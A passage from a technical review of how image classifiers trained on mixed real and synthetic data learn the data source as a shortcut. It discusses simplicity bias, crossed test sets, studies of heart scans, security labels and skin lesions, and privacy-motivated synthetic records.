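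The theorem also concerns only the counts in the dataset. It holds even if the synthetic images are perfect, because G still correctly records where each image came from. But a classifier can use G only if it can infer G from the image. If real and synthetic images were indistinguishable, filling the gaps would work as intended, and the best rule that ignored the bird would be right half the time. *From Fake to Real* therefore assumes that they differ in some detectable way.

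The theorem also doesn't measure how useful the remaining dependence is. It applies equally to the dataset with the gaps filled, where a classifier that ignores the bird can score 97.4%, and to the one with equal additions, where it can score 73.7%. A developer choosing between two ways of adding images would learn more by calculating the score of the best rule based on B and G, as in the table above.

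Actual networks seem to follow such rules only in part. *From Fake to Real* reports tests on SpuCo Animals, a dataset of dogs and birds in which 95% to 99.9% of each class appears against its usual background. The tests measured *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of class and background where the network does worst. Without synthetic images, it was 30.6% on real photographs. It rose to 59.5% when the researchers filled the gaps with synthetic images and to 48.9% when they added equal numbers to every group. A network that relied only on background and source would have scored close to zero, so both networks trained on the mixed images must have learned something about the animals. But training on the same synthetic and real images in separate stages raised worst-group accuracy to 72.6%, which suggests that mixing the sources had made the images less useful.

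A network that had learned to reverse the background rule for synthetic images would fail on synthetic animals in their usual surroundings. Worst-group accuracy on synthetic images is also consistent with this, at 68.7% with the gaps filled and 80.7% with equal additions. But the difference may simply be because the network trained with equal additions had seen synthetic images of every group.

In a test on faces, the researchers also pixelated and blurred the synthetic images and added noise to them, which probably made the data source easier to detect. Worst-group accuracy with the gaps filled fell from 36.5% to 29.5%. It fell by a similar amount when the network trained on the two sources separately, so worse training images may explain most of the decline.

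### Why networks favour simple features

When both the trace and the core feature predict the label, a classifier could use either or both. Much of the research on which one it will use concerns *simplicity bias*, the tendency of standard training to produce networks that rely on the simplest feature available.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. If one class has only positive values and the other only negative ones, one piece, a cut at zero, is enough. If the classes alternate in five separate blocks, the boundary needs four cuts, so the feature is more complex.

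The researchers then built datasets in which one simple feature and many complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which broke its link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature lowered the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex features at once made no difference, even when there were 249 of them. The networks were able to learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy with them once the researchers removed the simple one.

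A second dataset consisted of images, each with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. One class always paired a zero with a car, and the other a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. GoogLeNet, one of the four, could reach 95.4% accuracy using only the vehicles, but when the digit was present, changing the vehicle had no effect on its answers.

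The bias persisted even when the simple feature was less predictive than the complex ones. Shah and colleagues added noise that limited the simple feature to 95% accuracy, while each complex feature still gave 100%. Networks of six sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data, and fell to about 50% when the researchers shuffled the simple feature. Preferring the simple feature therefore reduced accuracy even on data of the same kind as the training set.

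These extreme results come from datasets built to produce a clean contrast, and the researchers only conjecture that they apply more widely. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain that such studies use artificial data because there is no general definition of a feature. Researchers therefore choose images in which the features are easy to separate, such as a digit above a photograph. A generator trace spread through the whole image is harder to isolate.

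How simple a trace is can also depend on how the image is represented. A linear classifier could detect the trace that Frank and colleagues found in StyleGAN's faces when they represented the images as frequencies, but not when they used pixels. An image network starts from pixels, but its early layers apply small filters that can respond to fine repeating patterns, so it could probably turn such a trace into a simple feature within a few layers. Recognising a disease or a bird is likely to take more layers.

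The reversed-background rule for birds is less simple. The classifier has to answer "landbird" for land in a real image and for water in a synthetic one, and no straight boundary through background and source can separate those two cases from the other two. Since evidence suggests that networks prefer simple features, shortcuts are more of a concern when one class is synthetic than when synthetic images are used to balance subgroups. The rule's complexity may partly explain why the networks on SpuCo Animals did not fully learn the shortcut.

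### Size, strength and number of examples

Properties other than simplicity also affect which feature a network relies on. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call its availability. They made images containing a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape was a clue to the label. When both clues were right 90% of the time and the circle was larger, a standard image network relied too heavily on the circle. It did so even when the circle was the less reliable clue, if the difference in size was large enough.

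Excessive reliance was measured by comparing each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. Using a second clue isn't always a mistake, because if two imperfect clues both help, the best classifier for the training data uses both. In simpler artificial data, networks with more layers relied more heavily on the more available feature, while linear models came close to the best classifier.

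A fingerprint usually covers the entire picture, so it is larger than any bird or lesion, which by this account makes it more available to a classifier. But it is also very faint, which makes it less available, because Hermann and colleagues treat a feature's strength as part of its availability. Their results don't settle whether size or faintness matters more for a typical generator.

The number of examples that follow the shortcut matters as well. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed this for linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs. They treated the training data as a set of clusters, such as landbirds on land or landbirds on water. Let π be a cluster's share of the examples, m the distance of its centre from zero, and σ² the variance of the examples around their centre. If the clusters have equal variance and lie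 in directions at right angles to one another, the trained network gives a cluster's direction a weight of size

$$w=\frac{\pi m}{\sigma^2+\pi m^2}$$

In the real bird photographs, each common group makes up 47.5% of the data and each rare group 2.5%. When m and σ² are both 1, their weights are 0.32 and 0.024, so a common group has about 13 times as much influence as a rare one. If σ² falls to 0.01, so that the examples are packed tightly around their centres, the weights are 0.98 and 0.71. The bias towards common groups is therefore much stronger when the examples within each group vary a lot, as photographs do.

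Networks also learn faster from common groups. In the same analysis, the error in a cluster's direction shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to σ² + πm². When σ² is 0.01, that rate is about 14 times higher for the common groups than for the rare ones. A network trained only briefly may therefore have learned little beyond what it can learn from the common groups.

A linear network is far simpler than the models developers use, but Lim and colleagues found a similar pattern in ResNet-18, a standard image network, on several datasets, including one of birds with the same 95% split as the example above. The shortcut features there predicted the label less well than the core features but were easier for the network to learn. Lim and colleagues found bias even in linear networks, whereas Hermann and colleagues found almost none, but the two groups studied different causes. Lim's group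 varied how many examples follow the shortcut, and Hermann's varied how prominent the feature is.

### A direct test with digits and heart scans

In 2024, Babu and colleagues at GE HealthCare and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras tested whether classifiers would use the source of the data, real or synthetic, as a shortcut. They varied the link between source and label with a number, α, which was both the fraction of the first class that was real and the fraction of the second class that was synthetic in the training set. At α = 1, the first class was entirely real and the second entirely synthetic. At α = 0, this was reversed, and at α = 0.5, both classes were half real and half synthetic.

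A rule that looked only at the source could therefore be right on a fraction α of the training images, or 90% of them at α = 0.9. The test set contained equal numbers of real and synthetic images of each class, so the same rule would score 50% there. It would be right on every image in two of the four groups and wrong on every image in the other two. The researchers scored each group separately, so they could see this pattern.

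The experiment used two tasks. In one, a network had to tell handwritten 2s from 4s. In the other, it had to tell ultrasound views of the heart that show two chambers from views that show all four.

| | Digits | Heart ultrasound |
|---|---|---|
| Training images per class | 6,000 | 400 |
| Test images per group | 1,000 | 100 |
| Classifier | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 |
| Passes through the training data | 50 | 15 |
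| Images per update | 128 | 64 |
| Generator | Diffusion model | Diffusion model guided by outlines of heart structures |

In the ultrasound experiment, the two-chamber views were the first class. At α = 1, the network did well on new images with the same pairing as in training, which were real two-chamber views and synthetic four-chamber views. On synthetic two-chamber views and real four-chamber views, its accuracy was close to zero. Random guessing would have given about 50%, so the network was classifying images by their source instead of by the view of the heart. At α = 0, the results were reversed. The digit experiment showed a similar trend.

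This is stronger evidence of a preference for the trace than the frog experiment, because the researchers scored both real and synthetic images of each class. The source and the anatomy each predicted the label perfectly in training, yet the network relied almost entirely on the source.

Accuracy was stable in all four groups when α was near 0.5. As α moved away from 0.5, accuracy on the mismatched groups fell gradually for digits but much more steeply for the heart scans. Babu and colleagues suggest that the network relies more on the easy clue in the heart scans because heart views are harder to recognise than digits. They conclude that the problem is likely to be more serious in medicine.

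That explanation fits the research on simplicity bias, but the experiment can't confirm it because the two tasks differed in many other ways, including the number of counterexamples. At α = 0.9, 10% of each class breaks the link between source and label, which is 600 images per class for the digits but only 40 for the heart scans. Forty images may be too few to teach a network what a four-chamber view looks like, however easy or hard the task is.

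Based on the settings in the table, the digit network also trained for longer, with about 4,700 updates compared with about 195 for the ultrasound network. If networks learn shortcut features first, as the analysis by Lim and colleagues suggests, the ultrasound network may not have trained long enough to learn others. The two generators may also have left traces of different strength, and the classifiers had different designs. The ultrasound scores are noisier because each group had only 100 test images. To isolate the effect of task difficulty, researchers would have to train the same network on both tasks, with equal numbers of images and updates and comparable generators.

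The researchers also report that the effect persisted regardless of the network's design and depth. They found it in two quite different networks, but each worked on a different task, so the experiment can't show whether depth strengthens or weakens the effect.

They recommend balanced mixing, with α close to 0.5. This makes G independent of the label, but a combination of G and another attribute can still predict the label. The bird dataset with the gaps filled has nearly equal proportions of real and synthetic images in both classes, equivalent to α = 0.5, yet a classifier can still benefit from a rule based on background and source. If most of the real two-chamber scans came from one hospital and most of the real four-chamber scans from another, a classifier could use hospital and source in the same way, even with mixing at α = 0.5.

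Balance also does not guarantee that synthetic images will help. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) describes disease classifiers trained on real scan slices plus 40,000 synthetic ones balanced across demographic groups. The researchers scored the classifiers by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. Adding the synthetic slices to all 58,499 real ones raised the average score on real test data from 0.784 to 0.852, and the score in the worst subgroup from 0.17 to 0.33. Adding them to only 500 real slices, which they outnumbered by 80 to 1, made the classifier worse. The researchers attribute the harm to the difference between synthetic and real slices. That difference remains even when G has no connection with the label.

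## Telling reliance on traces from other faults of synthetic data

A classifier trained on synthetic images can fail on real ones even if it doesn't rely on traces left by the generator. The generator may have produced too little variety, drawn the wrong object, got important details wrong or copied its training examples. Any of these faults can lower accuracy on real images, so low accuracy alone doesn't identify the cause. The remedies also differ. For example, better prompts can add variety but won't stop a classifier from using the data source as a clue.

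### Comparisons that separate the faults

| Fault | Comparison | Result that points to the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Low diversity | Vary the prompts but keep the same generator, or train on an equally narrow set of real images | Varied prompts help, or the narrow real set does just as badly |
| Wrong labels | Have people check a sample of the synthetic images | Images don't show the class on their label |
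| False or missing detail | Add the generator's artifacts to real images and train on those | The altered real images work better than fully synthetic ones |
| Memorised examples | Search the generator's training data for near-copies of its output | Near-copies turn up |
| Reliance on traces | Test on real and synthetic examples of every class | Accuracy depends on whether class and source go together as they did in training |

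Automatic checks can miss wrong labels. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, filtered their synthetic images with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches text. Three pictures of "flutes" that were obviously wrong to a person scored between 0.263 and 0.285, above the 0.249 that was enough to put a real picture in the top 30% for that class.

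A search for copies can check whether synthetic images duplicate test images or whether the generator memorised its training images, depending on which real images are searched. *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026) compared 1,727 synthetic faces with the 558 real faces in its test set and found no duplicates. The synthetic faces were typically less similar to the test faces than real training faces of other patients were. Both results make it unlikely that copied test images inflated the score. Testing for memorisation would have required searching the generator's own training images instead.

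### Crossed test sets

A *crossed test set* contains real and synthetic examples of every class, and researchers score each combination of class and source separately, as Babu and colleagues did with heart scans. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on synthetic scans of genuine security labels and real scans of tampered ones. The table compares a classifier that relies only on the data source with one that relies on signs of tampering but was trained on synthetic scans that lack some detail.

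| Test scans | Follows the data source | Learned from scans lacking detail |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, genuine | Right | Right |
| Real, genuine | Wrong | Often wrong |
| Synthetic, tampered | Wrong | Mostly right |
| Real, tampered | Right | Right |

Both classifiers do badly on real genuine scans, so they are hard to tell apart using a test set of real images. Testing them on synthetic tampered scans reveals the difference, because only the classifier that relies on a scan's source labels these scans genuine.

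One number can summarise the pattern. Let *a* be the accuracy on each group, with subscripts for source (S or R) and class (G or T). The advantage of the pairings seen in training is

$$\Delta=\frac{(a_{SG}+a_{RT})-(a_{RG}+a_{ST})}{2}$$

A classifier that predicts from the source alone has Δ = 1. If real images are harder than synthetic ones by the same amount in both classes, the difference cancels and Δ = 0. But if accuracy is 0.40 on real genuine scans and 0.95 on the other three groups, Δ is 0.275 even though the classifier is accurate on synthetic tampered scans. Researchers therefore need to report all four accuracies along with Δ.

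The synthetic test images must be new, correctly labelled and processed like the synthetic training images. They should also carry the same trace, which is not guaranteed if a separate generator made each class. The test can also mislead if the synthetic images are too uniform. For example, when only the real training scans contain glare, a classifier may learn to associate glare with tampering. It would then call a glare-free synthetic scan genuine whether or not it had detected a trace. Researchers can rule out this explanation by passing real tampered scans through the generator's decoder, which adds a trace but keeps the glare.

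The same principle applies to shortcuts that researchers plant themselves. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) added faint noise or small squares to skin photographs and chest X-rays. The marks were associated with one class in training but were equally common in both classes in the test set, so relying on them no longer helped.

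### The security-label study

Wimmer and colleagues tested only on real images, but they compared several combinations of training data. Their classifier checks scans for the "VOID" pattern that marks a peeled-off label as tampered with. The researchers had 43,517 factory photographs of individual labels and 289,309 scans by users. They set aside about a tenth of the labels, with all their scans, for testing, which gave them 26,990 genuine scans and 2,448 tampered ones.

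Two generators turned factory photographs into synthetic scans. BicycleGAN, a GAN, combines each photograph with a short random code, so it can produce many different scans from one photograph. Palette is a diffusion model. The researchers trained a separate version of each generator for each class, and each version made 50,000 scans. They then trained EfficientNet-B0, an image network pretrained on a large photograph collection, on different combinations of real and synthetic scans. They showed it the two classes equally often, so the shortage of tampered scans could not bias it towards labelling scans "genuine".

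The table gives averages over five runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

| Genuine training scans | Tampered training scans | Image size | Genuine accuracy | Tampered accuracy | Balanced accuracy, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | Cropped | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Real | Real | Full | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| BicycleGAN | BicycleGAN | Cropped | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
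| BicycleGAN | BicycleGAN | Full | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Palette | Palette | Cropped | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| BicycleGAN | Real | Cropped | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| BicycleGAN | Real | Full | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Palette | Real | Cropped | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Replacing the synthetic tampered scans in the training set with real ones lowered balanced accuracy on cropped BicycleGAN images from 0.83 to 0.56. If poor synthetic images were the only problem, this change should have helped. When both classes were synthetic, the classifier recognised 99% of real genuine scans, so the synthetic genuine scans were good enough to learn from. With real tampered scans in the training set, it recognised only 12% of real genuine scans.

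The direction of the errors also suggests that the classifiers relied on the trace. Those trained on genuine scans generated by BicycleGAN called nearly all real scans tampered, and the only real scans they had seen in training were tampered ones. Their higher accuracy on tampered scans is therefore not evidence that they could detect tampering. On the cropped images, the classifier would have called almost 24,000 of the 26,990 genuine scans tampered.

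Image quality doesn't explain the results either. Palette's scans were much closer to real ones than BicycleGAN's on a standard measure of the difference between two sets of images. Wimmer and colleagues expected them to be better training data, but classifiers trained on them did slightly worse when both classes were synthetic. Palette also seemed to have memorised some tampered scans, because it put the pattern in the same place as in the originals. The researchers argued that this was not a problem for the experiment, since a classifier trained on perfect copies should do as well as one trained on the real scans.

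Wimmer and colleagues concluded that the classifier relied on generator traces rather than the features of the classes, and called this the "only one plausible explanation". The evidence that the classifier followed the data source is strong, but generator traces are not the only plausible reason. The synthetic scans in the genuine class may have shown a narrower range of lighting and blur than the real tampered scans, and the classifier may have associated unusual lighting or blur with tampering. This is less likely for BicycleGAN, whose output was varied, but the researchers found Palette's output less diverse.

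The classifier could also have learned a trace of file processing rather than of the generator. The researchers padded the images for BicycleGAN with black borders and enlarged them, then shrank the output and removed the borders. Palette worked directly on cropped images, and its mixed training set did less badly. Chai and colleagues found with faces that a difference in resizing can be enough to identify the source. The researchers had already generated synthetic tampered scans, so they could have tested whether the classifiers labeled those scans genuine.

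It is also unclear why the classifiers trained on two synthetic classes fell short of the 0.91 reached with real data. A different version of the generator produced each class and left a slightly different fingerprint, so these classifiers could have used a shortcut too. But in some real scans the pattern covered only a small part of the label, and BicycleGAN never produced scans like these. The lack of such examples could explain many of the tampered scans that the classifier missed.

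The published tables contain errors that affect the Palette results most. Accuracies of 0.42 and 0.96 average 0.69, not the printed 0.76. The printed standard deviations over the five runs are 0.00 and 0.01 for the two classes but 0.05 for their average. An average can't vary more than both of the two numbers it is computed from, so accuracy on genuine scans must have varied more than the table indicates. Both 0.69 and 0.76 are still below the 0.81 that Palette reached with two synthetic classes, so the mixed set did worse either way.

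Finally, the researchers tried to remove the fingerprints. One method subtracted the average difference between synthetic and real spectra from every synthetic image, and the other erased the spectral peaks. Neither solved the problem, and the classifiers mostly got worse. The published figures don't support a more precise comparison, because the Palette rows for mixed training sets after removal repeat the BicycleGAN rows exactly. The failure also doesn't show that the fingerprints were harmless, since they were still visible afterwards. Erasing the peaks also altered the colours and brightness of some images, which may have given the classifier a new clue.

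A similar pattern appeared with a modern text-to-image generator. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) trained a network on groups of classes one after another. For each new group, the training data contained real photographs of the new classes and synthetic images in place of the photographs of earlier classes. The network could still tell the earlier classes apart when it had to choose only among classes from the same group. When it could choose any class, it assigned most real photographs of earlier classes to the newest group.

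The synthetic images had therefore preserved much of what distinguished the earlier classes from one another. Part of the difference arises because choosing among fewer classes is easier, and networks that learn in stages tend to forget earlier classes anyway. But when the network erred, it tended to choose classes with real training images, as in the security-label study.

### Adding artifacts to real images

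Geng and colleagues tried to separate the effect of artifacts from that of wrong content. They fine-tuned CLIP for particular tasks, such as distinguishing aircraft models, using either images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 or real images from LAION-2B, the dataset on which Stable Diffusion was trained. To measure what each version had learned, they trained a new final layer on real images for the task.

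On aircraft, accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7% with 139,000 synthetic images, and to 82.7% with the same number of real ones. Matching 15,000 real images took 500,000 synthetic ones. Many of the synthetic aircraft had the wrong arrangement of engines or wheels, details that can distinguish one model from another.

The researchers then added noise to the real images and used the generator, Stable Diffusion, to remove it. This introduced the generator's artifacts while leaving the content of the images mostly unchanged. A parameter γ, ranging from 0 to 1, controlled the amount of noise. Low values changed mainly fine texture, while values of 0.6 or more could damage details such as engines and wheels in the images.

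Any amount of alteration reduced accuracy on aircraft. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday objects and animals, accuracy didn't fall significantly until γ reached 0.5. But images altered at γ = 0.5 were still better training data than fully synthetic ones, so artifacts could not account for the whole gap, and wrong details and unrealistic composition must also have contributed. Aircraft images with visibly damaged engines and wheels still worked better than synthetic ones. Geng and colleagues suggested this was because the damaged images kept the composition of the original photographs.

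All classes in this experiment received the same treatment, so the presence of artifacts gave no information about the label and could not serve as a shortcut. The decline in accuracy may instead reflect lost detail, or the difference between altered training images and unaltered test images. If only half the aircraft models had received artifacts, the harm could have been much greater, and even very small values of γ might have caused it.

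A newer experiment altered the content even less. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, compressed real photographs and decoded them with the decoders of three latent diffusion models. They then trained classifiers on the decoded images and tested the classifiers on unaltered photographs.

| Training photographs | Full images | Fine detail only | Broad structure only |
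|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73.0% | 51.6% | 64.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 decoder | 70.5% | 37.6% | 63.1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL decoder | 69.7% | 37.1% | 62.8% |
| Flux decoder | 70.6% | 37.7% | 63.4% |

Decoding reduced accuracy by only about three percentage points on full images, but by about 14 points when the classifiers had to rely on fine detail. The classifiers evidently made up for most of the damage by using broader structure. Here too, images from every class passed through the same decoder, so the experiment does not show how strongly a classifier would use the decoder's trace if that trace predicted the label.

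### Missing variety

*Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data* (Wang, Schmedding and Huber, 2023) attributes most of the harm from synthetic data to missing content. The researchers made two synthetic copies of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one with a diffusion model (LSGM) and one with a GAN (StyleGAN-XL). They trained a classifier on the real images and on each copy, then tested each classifier on all three sets. Where the training and test source are the same, the table shows the score on the training images.

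| Trained on | Real images | LSGM images | StyleGAN-XL images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 96.34% | 93.54% | 98.68% |
| LSGM images | 85.76% | 97.71% | 99.11% |
| StyleGAN-XL images | 78.90% | 91.14% | 99.82% |

The classifier trained on real images did well on synthetic ones, but those trained on synthetic images did much worse on real ones. Wang, Schmedding and Huber inferred that the generators had omitted unusual combinations, such as a car in the sea, and produced a simplified version of the collection. They argued that badly distorted images would have confused the classifier trained on real data.

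However, reliance on traces could produce the same imbalance. A classifier trained on synthetic images may use small differences between the traces in different classes, which real photographs lack, while one trained on real images has no reason to use a generator's trace and may ignore it. The synthetic images were also easy partly because the researchers kept only those that another classifier, trained on real data, could label with more than 80% confidence.

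The scores across generators are better evidence of missing variety than of reliance on traces. If the classifier trained on StyleGAN-XL images had depended mainly on that generator's traces, it should have scored poorly on images from a diffusion model. It scored 91.14% on those images and 78.90% on real photographs. The two generators may share some traces, and the confidence filter made both sets of generated images easier to classify, but most of the gap seems more likely to come from a lack of unusual real-world examples.

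A classifier trained on real images can fail on synthetic ones. Seth, Bhandari and Lakara (2023), in *Analyzing Effects of Fake Training Data on the Performance of Deep Learning*, tested classifiers separately on real and GAN-made pictures of clothing. The classifier trained on real pictures was right on 9.79% of the synthetic ones, about the level of guessing among ten classes. The one trained on synthetic pictures was right on 58.39% of the real ones. Training on one synthetic picture for every five real ones gave about 87% accuracy on both. The real-trained classifier's failure can't be due to a shortcut based on generator traces, because it saw no synthetic pictures in training. The failure does show that the two sources differed greatly, perhaps because of a simple mismatch in processing.

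Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that missing variety became a bigger problem as generators improved. They tested thirteen openly available generators released between 2022 and 2025, giving each only the names of 200 ImageNet classes and training a classifier on its pictures. Accuracy on real photographs consistently declined as the generators got newer. The newer generators followed instructions better and made more attractive pictures, but their pictures of a class were often too similar to one another.

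To add variety, the researchers prompted the generators with detailed descriptions of real photographs instead of class names. The generators and their decoders stayed the same, so the gain in accuracy must have come mainly from the content of the pictures. The descriptions made little difference to classifiers limited to small patches of texture. Better prompts can therefore supply missing variety but don't repair fine detail. The descriptions also require real photographs, which a developer who wants to replace real data may not have.

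*Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) found a similar decline with 130,000 images from each of four older generators. Classifiers trained on generated images of 100 ImageNet classes reached 59.24% accuracy on real photographs when the images came from version 1.5 of a latent diffusion model, 55.92% with version 2.1 and 52.8% with the XL version. The researchers suspected that lower diversity caused the decline but did not isolate its effect in that comparison.

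*Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) examined how difficult individual synthetic images were to classify. Classifiers trained on real data recognised synthetic examples more often than comparable real ones, which suggests that the generators mostly produced typical members of each class. But the researchers had picked about 50 good examples per method by hand, and people may tend to choose pictures that are easy to recognise.

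### Copied artifacts in skin-lesion images

Generators can also copy spurious features from their training data. Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022), in *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, studied photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. A dark frame around the lesion was more common in the malignant cases. Like the metal tokens in the chest X-rays, the frame is spurious but isn't a generator trace.

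The researchers marked such features by hand in 6,000 images. They used one conditional GAN trained on both classes and two unconditional GANs, each trained on a single class. The table gives the number of images per 1,000 that have frames.

| Images | Benign | Malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 57 | 251 |
| Conditional GAN | 84 | 365 |
| Unconditional GANs | 78 | 381 |

Frames became more common in both classes, but the ratio between the classes hardly changed, from 4.4 to 1 in the real images to 4.3 to 1 with the conditional GAN and 4.9 to 1 with the unconditional GANs. The GANs more clearly amplified the difference in how the frames looked. Frames in synthetic benign images were almost invisible, while synthetic malignant images had large black frames or strong shading at the edges. Other features, including short hairs and rulers, became rarer, and some of the rarest disappeared.

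To test whether classifiers relied on frames, the researchers inserted five different frames into each of the 7,530 real test images and counted how many diagnoses changed. On average, 129 changed for a classifier trained only on real images. Adding synthetic images from the conditional GAN raised the number to 223, while adding those from the unconditional GANs lowered it to 59. The effect varied greatly with the choice of frame, so the apparent improvement may not be reliable. A classifier that passes this test for reliance on frames could still rely on traces.

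The training set made a source shortcut possible. The researchers added 15,000 synthetic malignant images to 4,085 real ones and left all 26,033 benign images real. A rule that labeled every synthetic image malignant and every real image benign would have been right on 90.9% of the training images but would have missed every malignant lesion in the test set. Yet the F1 score, which combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often its positive answers are right, was 91.52% with the unconditional GAN's images and 91.99% with real data alone. A classifier that missed every malignant lesion could not have scored that high.

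The real malignant images probably prevented the collapse seen with the security labels, where the genuine class had no real examples. But Mikołajczyk and colleagues did not test on synthetic images, so they could not tell whether the classifier relied partly on traces in such images.

### Where synthetic images helped

Synthetic images can improve results on real data even when they contain traces. In Geng and colleagues' comparison, 110,000 synthetic images raised accuracy at recognising textures from 56.3% to 59.6%, measured without training a new final layer. Real images from the generator's training set did at least as well in every task, but a developer may not have access to that set. Adding synthetic images of aircraft to the full set of real ones made the model worse than using the real images alone.

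Some of the best evidence for a benefit comes from rare classes. In October 2026, *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* reported that adding synthetic faces raised average accuracy per class on real faces from 87.23% to 89.15%. The gain is modest, given standard deviations between training runs of 1.18 and 0.80 percentage points. The researchers also chose the best version of each model using the same images as for the final score, which tends to make scores too high.

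*AugGen* (2025) avoided mixing real and synthetic images within a class. It trained a generator on the same data as the recognition model, then blended existing classes to create new ones. Every synthetic image belonged to a new class, so the trace could not help a model choose between the real classes. *AugGen* reported that the additional images could improve recognition.

*When Generative Augmentation Hurts* (2026) compared a GAN with an adapted version of Stable Diffusion for adding images to rare classes. The GAN's images made the classifier more biased against the rarest classes, and the results suggested that this harm began somewhere below 20 to 50 real images per class. One possible cause is low variety, which is likely when a GAN learns from so few images. Another is that the classifier relied on the generator's trace, which would be a better clue to the label in these classes because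 they would contain the highest proportion of synthetic images after balancing. Separating the two causes would require testing the classifier on synthetic images of both common and rare classes.

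## Synthetic data used to protect privacy

Developers who enlarge a training set with synthetic data can choose how many examples to add to each class. When they use synthetic data to protect privacy, that choice often depends on which records are sensitive, and in medicine those tend to be ill patients' records. Protecting privacy this way can therefore link the data source G to the label.

### Replacing only the sensitive class

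Suppose a hospital wants outsiders to build a classifier for a stigmatised disease. It releases the real records of 1,000 healthy volunteers who agreed to share them, and 1,000 synthetic records in place of its patients' real ones. A developer sets aside 200 records of each kind for testing and trains on the rest. A classifier that detects only whether a record is synthetic will be right on all 400 test records.

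In a clinic every record is real, so this classifier labels everyone healthy. Its sensitivity, the share of ill people it identifies, is 0%, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it labels healthy, is 100%. If 50 of the next 1,000 visitors have the disease, it misses all 50 but is still right 95% of the time. A test on real people could therefore look reassuring if it measured only overall accuracy.

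The example assumes that the classifier detects the trace perfectly and uses no other feature. The security-label classifiers came close to doing this, with the roles of the two classes reversed.

Adding 1,000 synthetic healthy records would not be enough, because every real record in the training set would still be healthy and the classifier could still learn that real means healthy. The hospital would also have to withdraw the real healthy records or add real records of sick patients, and its privacy rules forbid the second option. The simplest solution is to use one generator for both classes and release no real records.

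### A separate generator for each class

Institutions that can't pool their records may each train a generator. If a specialist clinic has only patients and a screening programme has mostly healthy people, each generator will produce mostly one class. The released data contains no real records, but a classifier can still predict the label from the traces each generator leaves, as it can with images.

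An outside developer can check for these spurious features only if the publisher records which generator made each example. *Synthetic Data, Real Errors* (van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar, 2023) advises publishers to release several synthetic datasets made with different random seeds, keep them distinguishable and describe the generator. This advice was meant to make models trained on the data more reliable, but the same information would let a developer look for shortcuts.

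### Anonymised faces, scans and voices

Developers sometimes alter only part of a record, and only in some records. For example, if they disguise patients' voices but not those of healthy volunteers, a classifier can learn to detect the disguise instead of the illness. The same problem can arise even if they blur every face in a set of images. Pictures of people contain faces to blur and pictures of cars don't, so a classifier can use a blurred patch as a sign that a person is present.

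In *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023) hid the faces in training images by blurring them, covering them with grey masks or replacing them with GAN-generated faces. They trained networks to locate people in these images, then tested the networks on the original images. The table gives average precision for people, from 0 to 100. Average precision is higher when a network finds more people with fewer false alarms.

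| Image collection | People with a detectable face | Original faces | Blurred | Masked | GAN faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K (street scenes) | 7% | 32.0 | 31.7 | 31.4 | 31.6 |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 25% | 35.0 | 34.9 | 34.9 | 35.0 |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 64% | 55.7 | 50.3 | 49.9 | 54.3 |

Hiding faces barely affected performance on the street scenes, where the researchers' software could not find a face for most people. On COCO, blurring or masking faces lowered the score by more than five points, while replacing them with GAN-generated faces lowered it by only 1.4. The COCO network also had a different task, locating points on the body, but the researchers saw a similar drop when they trained a network on COCO to outline objects.

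Hukkelås and Lindseth thought it likely that the networks had learned to associate blurring and masking with people. Performance dropped more where more people had hidden faces, which fits this explanation. But a network that has never seen a clear face may also do worse because it lacks that information. Blurring patches in pictures without people would help distinguish these explanations, since a network that relied on blur should detect people there.

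Blurring whole bodies reduced the score on Cityscapes from 35.0 to 2.1, masking them reduced it to 0.7, and replacing them with GAN-generated bodies reduced it to 20.3. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because masks and heavy blurring leave little of a person to learn from. *DisguisOR* (2023) and *LDFA* (2023) instead ran existing face detectors on anonymised images. The detectors found realistic synthetic faces much more easily than blackened or blurred ones, but this does not show what a network would learn from training on such images.

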